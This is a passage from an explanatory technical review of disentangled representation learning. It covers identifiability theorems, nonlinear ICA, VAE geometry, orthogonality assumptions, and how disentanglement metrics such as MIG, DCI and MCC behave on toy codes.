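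Now suppose z₁ is the position of a sprite, z₂ is its size, and a function g draws the image. We can define a second function that rotates w back to z and then applies g. If we draw w from a standard normal distribution, this second function produces the same images with the same probabilities. The sprite at z = (1, 0) in the first model is the sprite at w = (0.71, 0.71) in the second. An encoder that recovers z has separated the factors of the first model and mixed those of the second, and we cannot tell from the images which model produced them. More data does not help, because both models produce the same distribution of images. Penalizing total correlation doesn't help either, because total correlation is zero for both codes.

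With uniform variables, rotation alone turns the square into a diamond, so we first convert each variable to a normal one, then rotate and convert back. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which gives the probability of a value below its argument. Then Φ⁻¹ turns a uniform variable into a normal one, and Φ turns it back. The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes roughly (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71) and returns as (0.76, 0.76). The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. So moving only the first factor, from 0.5 to 0.84, moves both coordinates of the new code, even though the new code also fills the square uniformly. The new code therefore lacks the diamond shape that linear ICA would use to detect a rotation.

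The general proof works in the same way. It converts each coordinate to a uniform variable using that coordinate's cumulative distribution function, then to a normal variable, applies any orthogonal matrix without zero entries, and reverses the conversions. There are infinitely many such matrices, so there are infinitely many functions f. The proof needs a density, so it does not strictly cover dSprites, whose factors take finitely many values. But the code x + y and x + 2y modulo 32 from the first section has the same effect there.

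The theorem provides other independent codes in which every coordinate depends on every factor. It only covers independent factors, but the problem remains without that assumption. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove that a model with any fixed prior over z is unidentifiable, whether or not the prior makes the coordinates independent.

### What the theorem leaves open

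The theorem places no restriction on g, the function that generates the images. If g is simple, the alternative that first undoes a rotation or a warp may be more complicated. A method that favors some decoders over others could then select the true factors, even though both models fit the data perfectly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that their theorem does not account for whatever structure real generative processes have, and that some models may naturally converge on the true factors.

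So a β-VAE may still succeed on dSprites, but the theorem implies that any success must come from an inductive bias that suits the data. Among solutions that fit equally well, the method must favour the true ones. The VAE's decoder and its coordinate-wise noise supply one inductive bias, and the experiments published with the theorem tested how dependable it is.

Another response is to change the data. Research on nonlinear ICA turned to time series and grouped observations, where the data points are not just independent draws from a single distribution (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*).

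### Time, class and other side information

Suppose two independent Gaussian sources are recorded for two minutes. In the first minute, both have variance 1. In the second, the first source has variance 9 and the other still has variance 1. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees leaves the distribution of the first minute unchanged. In the second minute, however, each rotated coordinate has variance 5 and their covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Requiring the coordinates to be independent within each minute therefore rules out the rotated axes.

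Hyvärinen and Morioka built a training method on this idea, called time-contrastive learning, and with it gave the first general identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA. They cut a time series into segments and train a network to classify which segment each data point comes from. Let h(x) be the output of the last hidden layer and p_τ(x) the density of the data in segment τ. With unlimited data, a perfect classifier and segments of equal length,

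w_τ · h(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x),

where w_τ and b_τ are the classifier's weights and bias for segment τ. Rewriting the densities in terms of the sources introduces a term for how the mixing function stretches space. But the mixing function is the same in every segment, so this term cancels, and the right-hand side becomes

Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + a constant for each segment.

For Gaussian sources with changing variance, q(s) = −s²/2 and λᵢ(τ) is one over the variance of source i in segment τ. There is one such equation per segment. If the sources' variances change in sufficiently different ways, solving the equations shows that the values q(sᵢ) are a linear transformation of h(x). The network has then undone the nonlinear part of the mixing, and linear ICA can undo the remaining linear part.

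The proof also assumes that the mixing is smooth and invertible, that the sources are independent within each segment, and that h has as many outputs as there are sources. If the variances of the two sources always rose and fell together, the rotation would work in every segment and the guarantee would no longer hold. In simulations with 20 sources, Hyvärinen and Morioka recovered the sources reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures on which the competing methods failed. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell as the mixing became more nonlinear.

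Khemakhem and colleagues extended the approach to VAEs. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u), where u is another observed variable, such as a time index or a class label. The coordinates need only be independent given u, so they may be correlated across the whole dataset. Let k be the number of parameters through which u controls each coordinate's distribution; a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has k = 2. With n coordinates, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 values of u at which the parameters differ in linearly independent ways, so five such Gaussian coordinates would need 11 values. If the decoder is also one-to-one and some smoothness conditions hold, the model recovers the true factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

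A variable u, such as a class label, still does not identify Gaussian factors if it changes only their means. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns a mean shift of (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), but the rotated factors remain independent with variance 1. The rotated model therefore fits the data equally well for every value of u.

With five artificial sources and 40 segments of 1,000 points each, the correlation between the iVAE's coordinates and the true sources averaged above 0.95. A plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover the sources from the same data. *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that the iVAE's guarantee requires an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, infinite data and the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim for discrete observations after finding an error in the proof, so the theorem doesn't cover a decoder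 that treats every pixel as black or white, as β-VAEs do on dSprites.

### Pairs that differ in few factors

Consecutive video frames usually have the same values for most factors. If only a sprite's horizontal position changes, a code with a coordinate for that position changes in one coordinate, while a rotated code changes in two. A model that has to represent each pair of frames as a change in one coordinate cannot use the rotated code.

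In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed when such supervision is sufficient, including supervision from pairs that match in a factor and pairs ranked by one. Their paired-data setting requires someone to record which factors change. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that knowing how many factors change can be enough. In their model, the second image keeps a random set S of the first image's factors and draws new values for the other k. The factors must be independent and continuous with identical distributions, the map from factors to images must be smooth and invertible, and k must be fixed and known. For every factor i, two randomly chosen sets S and S′ must also have a positive probability of sharing only i. Any model of this form that matches the distribution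 of pairs then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

With the five factors of dSprites, changing one factor per pair doesn't satisfy the last condition, because any two sets of four shared factors have at least three in common, but changing two factors does. Meeting the condition seems less important in practice, since the paper's method performed better when fewer factors changed.

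That method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which factors a pair shares. It encodes both images and computes the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions for each coordinate. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3, 4.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 2.1 and only the third coordinate counts as changed. For each of the other four, the method replaces the two distributions with their average, which both images then share. It trains on the β-VAE objective for both images.

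On five datasets, Locatello and colleagues found that this approach clearly beat the six unsupervised VAE variants, and they could choose good models by reconstruction loss, without factor labels. Setting β = 1 usually worked best, so a heavier penalty on information was unnecessary when pairs were available. However, the experimenters made the pairs by resampling the datasets' known factors. If every pair had instead differed in only one of x + y and x − y, the same argument would favour a code for these sums and differences.

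### Known actions

Scientists studying a physical system often know not only that something changed but also which experiment they performed. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge in a setting where actions don't change the system's hidden properties, but the outcomes of different actions depend on different properties. For example, gravity exerts a force mg on an object at rest, which depends only on the mass m, while a fixed electric field exerts a force qE, which depends only on the charge q.

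Their theorem is about minimal representations, in which each experiment uses only some of the coordinates and its outcome determines those coordinates exactly. In every minimal representation, the coordinates that several experiments share are separate from all the rest. Suppose the available experiments are gravity alone, the electric field alone, and both together. A code consisting of m and m + q, where m is the mass and q is the charge, is not minimal, because predicting the electric force takes both numbers, and the force is a single number that cannot determine both. So m and q must be separate. Without the experiment that uses the electric field alone, the code m and m + q would be minimal, and the theorem would separate only the mass.

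Muñoz-Gil and colleagues also trained a VAE variant, in which the action decides how much noise each coordinate receives, to predict an object's path after a collision or in an electric field. They expected the electric field to require both mass (m) and charge (q). The network instead learned one coordinate for m and another for q/m, which alone determines the path in an electric field. Physicists also use the charge-to-mass ratio, but further training on these two experiments would not have isolated the charge the researchers expected. When they added a strong external magnetic field that made both outcomes depend on both properties, each coordinate became a mixture of mass and charge.

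### Sparse dynamics

In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) rely on each parameter affecting only a few parts of a system, rather than on known actions. Suppose θ₁ affects only the variable x₁, and θ₂ affects only x₂. A model that replaces θ₁ and θ₂ with half their sum and half their difference needs both new parameters to predict either variable, so it has four connections between parameters and variables instead of the true model's two. Choosing the model with the fewest connections rules out this mixture.

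This doesn't work for every system. Suppose we list the parameters that affect each variable. The theorem separates all the parameters if each one is the only parameter common to all the lists it appears on. It also assumes that the learned model reproduces the trajectories exactly with no more connections than the true system has, that the number of parameters is known, and that the parameters' effects vary enough to tell them apart.

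Connections that are active only some of the time can help identify the true factors. One test system is a particle with separate horizontal and vertical damping and a spring attached to the origin. The horizontal motion depends on both the horizontal damping and the spring, so a single fixed graph cannot isolate the damping. But the spring goes slack near the origin, where the horizontal motion depends only on the horizontal damping.

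Baumgartner and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems with eight random seeds each. A decoder that penalised connections and let them vary with the state recovered the parameters almost perfectly on all four. A decoder that learned a single fixed graph did so only on the two systems where a fixed graph is enough according to the theorem. Decoders without the sparsity penalty predicted the trajectories about equally well but generally mixed the parameters, so a good fit did not imply the right factors, as in the impossibility theorem. However, an ordinary transformer also recovered the parameters well on colliding balls.

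### Augmentation and the choice of invariance

In contrastive learning, an augmentation such as cropping or colour distortion turns each image into two views, and the network learns to represent those two views similarly and views of different images dissimilarly. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors into content c, which the augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. The paper allows the factors to depend on one another, and content may influence style.

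Their main theorem concerns a smooth encoder g, with as many outputs as there are content factors and each output between 0 and 1, that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are two views and H is the entropy of the representation. The usual contrastive loss, InfoNCE, approaches an objective of this kind as the number of comparison images grows. The theorem assumes continuous factors, a smooth invertible map from factors to images, and some chance that the augmentation changes each style factor. Under these conditions g(x) is an invertible function of the content alone.

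Part of the proof uses the percentile construction from nonlinear ICA. Applying it to the content gives a code that is identical for both views and uniformly distributed, and the uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy. Every other optimal encoder must therefore also match the views perfectly and have uniform outputs. An encoder that responded to style would give different outputs for some pairs, and one that lost part of the content could not have uniform outputs. The guarantee applies to content as a block, so the individual content factors may still be mixed inside it.

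The encoder also need not be invariant in the strict sense that I(z;s) = 0. In simulations with five content and five style factors, the representation predicted content with an R² (share of variance explained) of at least 0.98 in every setting. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the factors were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. The encoder does not respond to a change in style alone, but a representation of content carries information about style if content predicts style.

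The results fit the theorem less well on rendered images of seven kinds of object. The table gives scores for predicting each factor from the learned representation. Guessing would score about 0.14 for class.

| Difference between views | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
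| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rotating the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New hues set in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The networks mostly discarded what the augmentation changed, as the theorem predicts, but they also discarded some of what it left unchanged. With small crops alone, the representation held the background hue and nothing about the object, even though adding colour distortion to the same kind of crops allowed perfect classification. Background hue was probably enough to match most views, so the networks could do well in training without learning anything harder.

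The designer's choice of augmentation largely decides which factors survive. Colour distortion removes hue, which is harmless for telling a horse from a cow but would ruin a system that sorts tomatoes by ripeness. The designer also can't fully control which factors are removed, because an operation on pixels can change several at once. For example, rotating an image also moves any object that isn't at its centre, and the network trained on rotated images lost most of the information about position too.

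## How the geometry of the decoder selects particular axes

A standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation, so it gives a VAE no reason to prefer coordinates for position and size over two mixtures of them. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) make this precise in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. If we rotate every code and let the decoder undo the rotation, the likelihood stays the same. The VAE's lower bound also stays the same if the encoder can output any distribution. In practice, however, the encoder outputs only one standard deviation per coordinate, so its noise must be independent across coordinates. Rotating a code usually makes its noise correlated, and the encoder cannot produce correlated noise. VAEs were probably restricted to independent noise for computational convenience, which is why the title says "by Accident".

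### Why independent noise favours orthogonal directions

The relevant property of the decoder f is its Jacobian J, the table of its partial derivatives. Column j of this table, cⱼ = ∂f/∂zⱼ, lists how fast each pixel changes as coordinate j changes. Small noise ε in the code moves the decoded image by about Jε. Since the noise is independent across coordinates, the average squared error it adds is

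E‖Jε‖² = Σ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖².

Reducing the noise reduces this error but raises the KL penalty, which is about −½ ln σⱼ² for each coordinate in use, plus a term in the means that rotation doesn't change. If the KL penalty is held fixed, the product of the noise variances is therefore fixed too, and training can change only how the precision is divided among the coordinates.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that turns two coordinates, x and y, into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Its columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths of 50 and 3, so the added error is 50σₓ² + 3σ_y². If the budget fixes the product of the two variances at 0.0001, equal variances of 0.01 give an error of 0.53. The error is lowest, at 0.245, when x has much less noise than y (variances of about 0.0024 and 0.041).

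If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the reconstructions without noise are identical, but the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. Both coordinates now matter about equally, so encoding one more precisely than the other gains little, and the lowest possible error with these axes is 0.524. The original axes are better but not quite optimal, because their columns have a dot product of −4. Rotating the original axes by about 5 degrees makes the columns orthogonal and lowers the error to 0.232.

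The same argument works for any number of coordinates. Once the VAE has allocated precision optimally, the remaining error depends only on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code doesn't change the volume that the columns span, and the product of their lengths is never less than that volume. The two are equal only when the columns are orthogonal, that is, when JᵀJ is diagonal.

For a nonlinear decoder, this holds near each image separately. Principal component analysis (PCA) also picks orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them, so a VAE resembles a local version of PCA. The paper's theorem assumes that every coordinate is either precise or pure noise. It is about minimising the sum of the logarithms of the errors, which isn't quite the VAE loss. A corollary removes the logarithm for a single image.

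Rolínek and colleagues tested the role of the noise by training a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise. On dSprites, this model's separation score, a version of the mutual information gap, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise. Its decoder was also much further from orthogonal. On a scale where zero is perfectly orthogonal, it scored 1.73, close to a random decoder's 1.86, while the ordinary β-VAE scored 0.76. The model with correlated noise therefore separated the factors less well, even though its more flexible encoder can approximate the true posterior more closely.

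The noise doesn't always select particular axes. If two columns are orthogonal and equally long, as they are for the horizontal and vertical position of a round dot, they stay that way under any rotation. If the dot's positions fill a square, the penalty on total correlation can still select the original axes.

### Changing the variance but keeping the factors

If VAEs follow local directions of variance, they should fail to separate the factors when those directions don't match them. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, built data with this mismatch from dSprites and 3D Shapes. They trained β-VAEs from many random starts and kept the ones that separated the factors best and worst. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern, computed from the image's true factors, to each image. The pattern had to make images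 easier to reconstruct from the badly separated code and harder from the well separated one. It could change a pixel by at most 0.175 on 3D Shapes and 0.1 on dSprites, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The factors and their independence did not change. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size to each pixel. The table gives the average mutual information gap on 3D Shapes over ten random seeds.

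| Method | Original images | Altered images | Images with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.06 on the original images, so the β-VAE lost nearly all of its advantage. SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both learn from sequences of images in which the factors change over time. SlowVAE has an identifiability proof, but its score still collapsed, which suggests that it had relied on the variance structure more than on the changes over time. PCL is not a VAE and adds no noise to its codes, and the alteration did not lower its score.

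The dSprites results are similar but less clear. The designed patterns lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14, and FactorVAE scored slightly lower with random noise than with the designed patterns. Zietlow and colleagues also tried other penalty weights on 3D Shapes. Much stronger penalties restored some separation, but only once models began to drop necessary coordinates, and the paper excludes those runs.

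An adversarial pattern like this is unlikely in ordinary photographs, but the experiment shows that high scores on these benchmarks depend on a match between the factors and the local variance. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably have that match.

### Independent mechanism analysis

Orthogonality can also serve as an assumption about the world. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, start from an idea in causal inference, that the separate mechanisms behind a system don't inform or influence one another. They apply it to the way each factor affects the data and require the columns of the true decoder's Jacobian to be orthogonal. This differs from statistical independence, which concerns how often combinations of factor values occur. When there are as many observed numbers as factors, they measure violations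 with the contrast

c(z) = Σ log‖∂f/∂zₖ‖ − log|det J|.

The independent mechanism analysis contrast compares the product of the column lengths with the volume the columns span, the same two quantities as in the VAE argument. For two columns at an angle α, it equals −log sin α, which is zero at 90 degrees and grows as the columns approach each other. Reordering the factors or transforming each one separately leaves the contrast unchanged (*Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, 2022). *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to data with more observed variables than factors, such as images.

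The assumption rules out many of the mixed codes behind the impossibility theorem. Suppose we observe two uniform factors directly, so that the true decoder is the identity and its columns are orthogonal everywhere. The warped rotation of the square described earlier also gives independent coordinates, but its decoder has to undo the warp. At the point where the factors are (0.84, 0.5), the columns of that decoder meet at about 118 degrees and the contrast is 0.12 nats, so independent mechanism analysis excludes it. The impossibility theorem still holds because it places no such restriction on the decoder.

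Gaussian factors are an exception. If we observe two standard normal factors directly, the rotation needs no warp, and the rotated decoder is as orthogonal as the original.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, prove that an ordinary VAE already includes this contrast in its objective. Suppose the decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ² to each output. When γ is large, the true posterior over codes is nearly Gaussian with covariance (JᵀJ)⁻¹/γ². The encoder can only output a diagonal covariance, so it can match the posterior only if the columns of J are orthogonal. The best encoder falls short by c(z), which gives

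VAE objective = log p(x) − c(z) + an error of order 1/γ².

The warped decoder above would therefore lose about 0.12 nats at that point, even though it models the data perfectly. A more flexible encoder would remove both this loss and the preference for orthogonal columns.

In an image experiment by Reizinger and colleagues, a plain VAE learned four factors of simple coloured sprites. Its coordinates correlated with the true factors at 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for vertical position, 0.989 for colour and 0.933 for size. The researchers left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which is ambiguous for symmetric shapes. They suspect that the VAE succeeded because they chose data that fit the orthogonality assumption. In a synthetic test, they applied an extra linear map that broke orthogonality, and recovery got worse.

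The proof also assumes an invertible decoder with as many inputs as outputs, a sufficiently powerful encoder, and very little decoder noise. It extends to the β-VAE when γ/√β is large. This condition is easier to meet when β is small, but β-VAEs on dSprites separate factors better at β = 4 than at β = 1, so the theorem can't fully explain the effect of β.

### Identifying correlated factors

Gresele and colleagues showed that orthogonality excludes known counterexamples, but not that it excludes all of them. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove a more general result, which also covers correlated factors. They make two main assumptions:

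1. Different factors change the observation in orthogonal directions at every point.
2. Every combination of factor values is possible, though some may be rare.

Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions determine the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Temperature and altitude, for example, are correlated, but a room on a mountain can be heated. If cold never occurred at low altitude, the second assumption would fail.

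Simon and colleagues use the position of a ball on a field to show why the second assumption is needed. We can describe the position by Cartesian coordinates (x, y) or by polar coordinates (distance from the centre and angle). Both systems are orthogonal, since in polar coordinates too, moving outwards is always at right angles to moving around the centre. But on a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, while a ball at the greatest possible distance from the centre must be in one of the four corners, so only four angles are possible at that distance. The second assumption therefore selects Cartesian coordinates. If the field were a slice of a ring, every distance could occur with every angle, and the same theorem would select polar coordinates. The coordinates selected therefore depend on which region the data cover as well as on how the factors act.

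The proof compares two codes that both satisfy the assumptions. With two factors, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Rescale each coordinate so that both codes fill a square. The map between the codes is smooth and invertible up to the boundary, so it takes edges to edges and corners to corners.
2. At each point, both decoders have orthogonal columns that span the same directions in the data. Apart from the lengths of the columns, they can differ only by a rotation or reflection R.
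3. Moving along an edge in one code must also move along an edge in the other. On the edges, R can therefore only swap axes or flip their signs.
4. Since R is constant along both edges that meet at a corner, all its derivatives in those two directions vanish there. A technical condition extends this to the mixed derivatives.
5. The maps are real-analytic, meaning that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere. R is therefore constant, and the codes differ only by order and separate transformations.

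The technical condition in step 4 excludes "purely joint variation" by requiring that if R doesn't change when each factor varies alone, it also doesn't change when they vary together. This rules out, for example, a rotation whose angle is the product of the two coordinates, because the angle is zero along two edges of the square but not inside it. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would not belong to any factor. But they state the condition for pairs of models, so nobody can check it from the true decoder alone, and without it the proof would cover only the boundary.

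The result for correlated factors also requires each factor to have a bounded range and the decoder to behave well up to the ends of that range. The result for independent factors allows unbounded ranges, but at most one factor may be Gaussian, and the decoder must satisfy a similar condition at the extremes.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the exact likelihood of the data. They used artificial data with three, six or nine factors, and trained half of the flows with a penalty on c(z). All the flows fitted the data about equally well. The table gives averages for six independent factors, with two VAEs for comparison.

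| Model | Correlation with true factors | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Results were similar for correlated factors, though the data included some uniformly distributed samples to ensure that every combination occurred. Recovery was worse with nine factors, which the paper attributes to training that converged on distorted codes.

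A flow without the penalty is also trained towards a prior with independent coordinates, so its poor separation is further evidence that independence is not enough to separate the factors. Simon and colleagues then ran the opposite experiment on images, giving a β-VAE a flexible encoder whose noise could be correlated. The mutual information gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3D Shapes. This agrees with the earlier test by Rolínek and colleagues, which used a less flexible encoder.

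Nobody has yet run the flow experiment on images, because the penalty requires computing the full Jacobian at every training step. How to enforce orthogonality with less computation is still an open problem.

### Whether named factors qualify

Simon and colleagues include orthogonality in their definition of a concept rather than testing for it in each dataset. The theorem therefore recovers concepts by construction, but these may not be the concepts people name.

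Some named factors meet the orthogonality condition. Enlarging a white square adds white pixels on every side, while moving it right adds them on the right and removes them on the left. The contributions from the left and right sides cancel in the dot product, so size and position are orthogonal. Horizontal and vertical position are not always orthogonal to each other. If a thin bar runs from bottom left to top right, moving it right changes nearly the same pixels in nearly the same way as moving it down, so the two columns are almost parallel. Tilted ellipses in dSprites have a milder form of this problem, which averages out over all orientations, but the theorem requires orthogonality at every point.

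The theorem doesn't cover some other factors. Shape in dSprites takes three discrete values, so we can't differentiate with respect to it. Rotation returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it doesn't fit on an interval with two ends.

Orthogonality also depends on how we measure the image. Doubling the brightness of half the pixels changes neither the factors nor the information about them, but it can change the angles between the columns. The faint patterns that Zietlow and colleagues added had a similar effect, though a person looking at the altered images would still name the same factors.

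In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) consider several alternative conditions. Like Simon and colleagues, they define factors by their effects on the data, so the factors may be correlated, and each may consist of several numbers. One condition requires different factors to affect entirely different pixels. This is stricter than orthogonality, since columns with no pixels in common always have a dot product of zero. If no factor can be split further in the same way, a learned decoder that also satisfies the condition recovers the factors near each point. Another theorem extends this to the whole space if the possible factor values form a suitably connected region.

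The condition suits a scene with two objects that never overlap, because each object has its own pixels. It can't separate an object's size from its position, because both affect the same edges, so the two would stay in one block. Matthes and colleagues also give a weaker condition that allows overlaps such as shadows and partial occlusion, as long as neither factor's pixels all lie within the other's. It also requires that the learned decoder have no more nonzero derivatives than the true one, and that its pattern of nonzero derivatives not depend on exact cancellations. This still excludes some familiar pairs, such as an object's colour and size, because changing the colour affects all of the object's pixels, including the edge pixels that change with its size.

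Some earlier identifiability results instead assume local isometry, which requires orthogonal directions and a constant effect size for every factor. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, give a case where this assumption fails. Changing the hue of an object on a black background affects its whole area, so the distance between the two images grows in proportion to the object's scale s. Changing its scale affects only a thin band at the edge, so the distance grows as √s. If the largest object is four times the scale of the smallest, the ratio between the two effects doubles across the dataset, whatever units we choose. Orthogonality alone allows this, because it restricts only the directions of the effects.

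FactoMap learns a grid of typical images, with similar images at neighbouring points. The user supplies the shape of the grid. For hue and scale, this was a cone, in which hue runs around a circle that grows with scale. The normalised mutual information between hue and the most informative coordinate was 0.89 for FactoMap and 0.67 for a β-VAE, which split the hue circle into two arcs. The β-VAE was better on scale, at 0.87 against 0.78.

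Zietlow and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 3D Shapes, and the least separated ones arranged two factors much like this cone, with wall hue as an angle and orientation as a radius. The mutual information gap penalises that arrangement because hue needs two coordinates. FactoMap avoids the problem only because the user already knows that one factor is circular and how its effect changes with the other. Gupta and colleagues have so far applied it to only two factors at a time.

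## How disentanglement is measured and where the measures fail

The mutual information gap is one of several scores for disentanglement. A representation that spreads a hue circle over two coordinates fails by this measure. Nearly all of these scores compare a representation with a list of true factors. Locatello and colleagues point out that every score in their 2019 comparison needs either many labels or the full process that generated the data. This is why most results come from artificial datasets such as dSprites.

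### Holding one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues evaluated their first β-VAEs with a metric later called the **BetaVAE score**. It is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor the two images in each pair share. The classifier takes as input the absolute difference between the images in each latent coordinate, averaged over many pairs. If a coordinate encodes only size, its average difference is zero exactly when the two images in every pair match in size.

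Kim and Mnih found a serious flaw in the classifier metric that Higgins and colleagues used. If a code separates every factor but one, the classifier can still reach 100%, because it learns to predict the missing factor whenever the coordinates for all the other factors differ. Kim and Mnih's dSprites model got a perfect score with no coordinate for orientation. So the 99.2% that Higgins and colleagues reported for four factors doesn't by itself show that their model had separated all four.

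The **FactorVAE score**, Kim and Mnih's replacement, holds one factor fixed across a batch and computes each coordinate's variance relative to its variance over the dataset. The classifier receives only the index of the coordinate with the lowest relative variance and predicts the factor that most often accompanies that coordinate. A model without a coordinate for orientation now fails when orientation is the fixed factor.

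### Tables of coordinates and factors

Four other scores start from a table with one row per coordinate and one column per factor. Each entry measures how much that coordinate reveals about that factor.

For the **mutual information gap (MIG)**, the entries are mutual information. Chen and colleagues take the two coordinates that know most about each factor vₖ and compute

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_first; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

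where K is the number of factors. They chose a gap so that the score would fall both when a code rotates the factors and when it stores a factor more than once. **SAP** (separated attribute predictability) also takes a gap between the best two coordinates, but measures how accurately each one predicts the factor.

**Modularity** scores each coordinate from its row of the mutual information matrix. If θ is the coordinate's largest mutual information with any of the K factors, and S is the sum of the squares of the row's other entries, the coordinate scores 1 − S/(θ²(K − 1)). Modularity is the unweighted average of these scores. It is lenient when there are many factors, since a coordinate that has equal mutual information with two of five factors and none with the other three still scores 0.75.

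**DCI** stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe, often a set of boosted decision trees, predicts each factor from the whole code, and Rᵢⱼ is the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. Dividing each row by its sum gives proportions pᵢⱼ, and

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log K,  D = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ,

where wᵢ is coordinate i's share of all the importance in the table. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, and informativeness is the accuracy of the probe. The coordinate that scored 0.75 on modularity gets 0.57 here.

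The **mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** measures recovery of the factors' actual values. It pairs each factor with a different coordinate so as to make the total correlation as large as possible:

MCC = (1/K) max over pairings π of Σₖ |corr(vₖ, z_π(k))|.

As *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) explains, rescaling a coordinate doesn't affect the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) when it uses Pearson correlation, and no monotone transformation affects it when it uses Spearman (rank) correlation. A coordinate that encodes a factor's values in shuffled order can have a mutual information gap (MIG) of 1 and an MCC near zero. Many papers also report R², the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the coordinates explains.

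### A toy case

Suppose two independent factors, a and b, each take integer values from 0 to 7 with equal probability, so each has an entropy of 3 bits. A clean code, (a, b), stores each factor in its own coordinate. A 45-degree mixture stores (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A third code, (a, a, b), stores the first factor twice.

| Score | Clean code | Mixture | Copied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 100% | 50% | 100% |
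| FactorVAE | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(SAP here uses a straight-line fit, and the DCI values assume that the probe divides importance evenly between equally useful coordinates.)

In the mixture, a + b has an entropy of 3.70 bits, and 3 bits remain once a is known, so the sum carries 0.70 bits about a. The difference carries the same amount, so the gap is zero. In the third code, both copies of a carry all 3 bits about it, so the gap for a is also zero, even though no coordinate mixes factors. The average reaches 0.5 only because of b. If the code also stored b twice, its MIG would be 0, the same as the mixture's.

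MIG can also be too high. If one coordinate is 8a + b, which determines both factors a and b, and the other coordinate is constant, the exact MIG is 1. DCI disentanglement is 0, because one coordinate encodes both factors.

The BetaVAE score detects the mixture only because a and b have the same spread. If the values of a were twice as far apart, pairs that share a would differ less in code than pairs that share b. A linear classifier could then identify the shared factor almost every time, even though the code mixes both. The FactorVAE score would stay at 50% because the two coordinates would still have equal variances.
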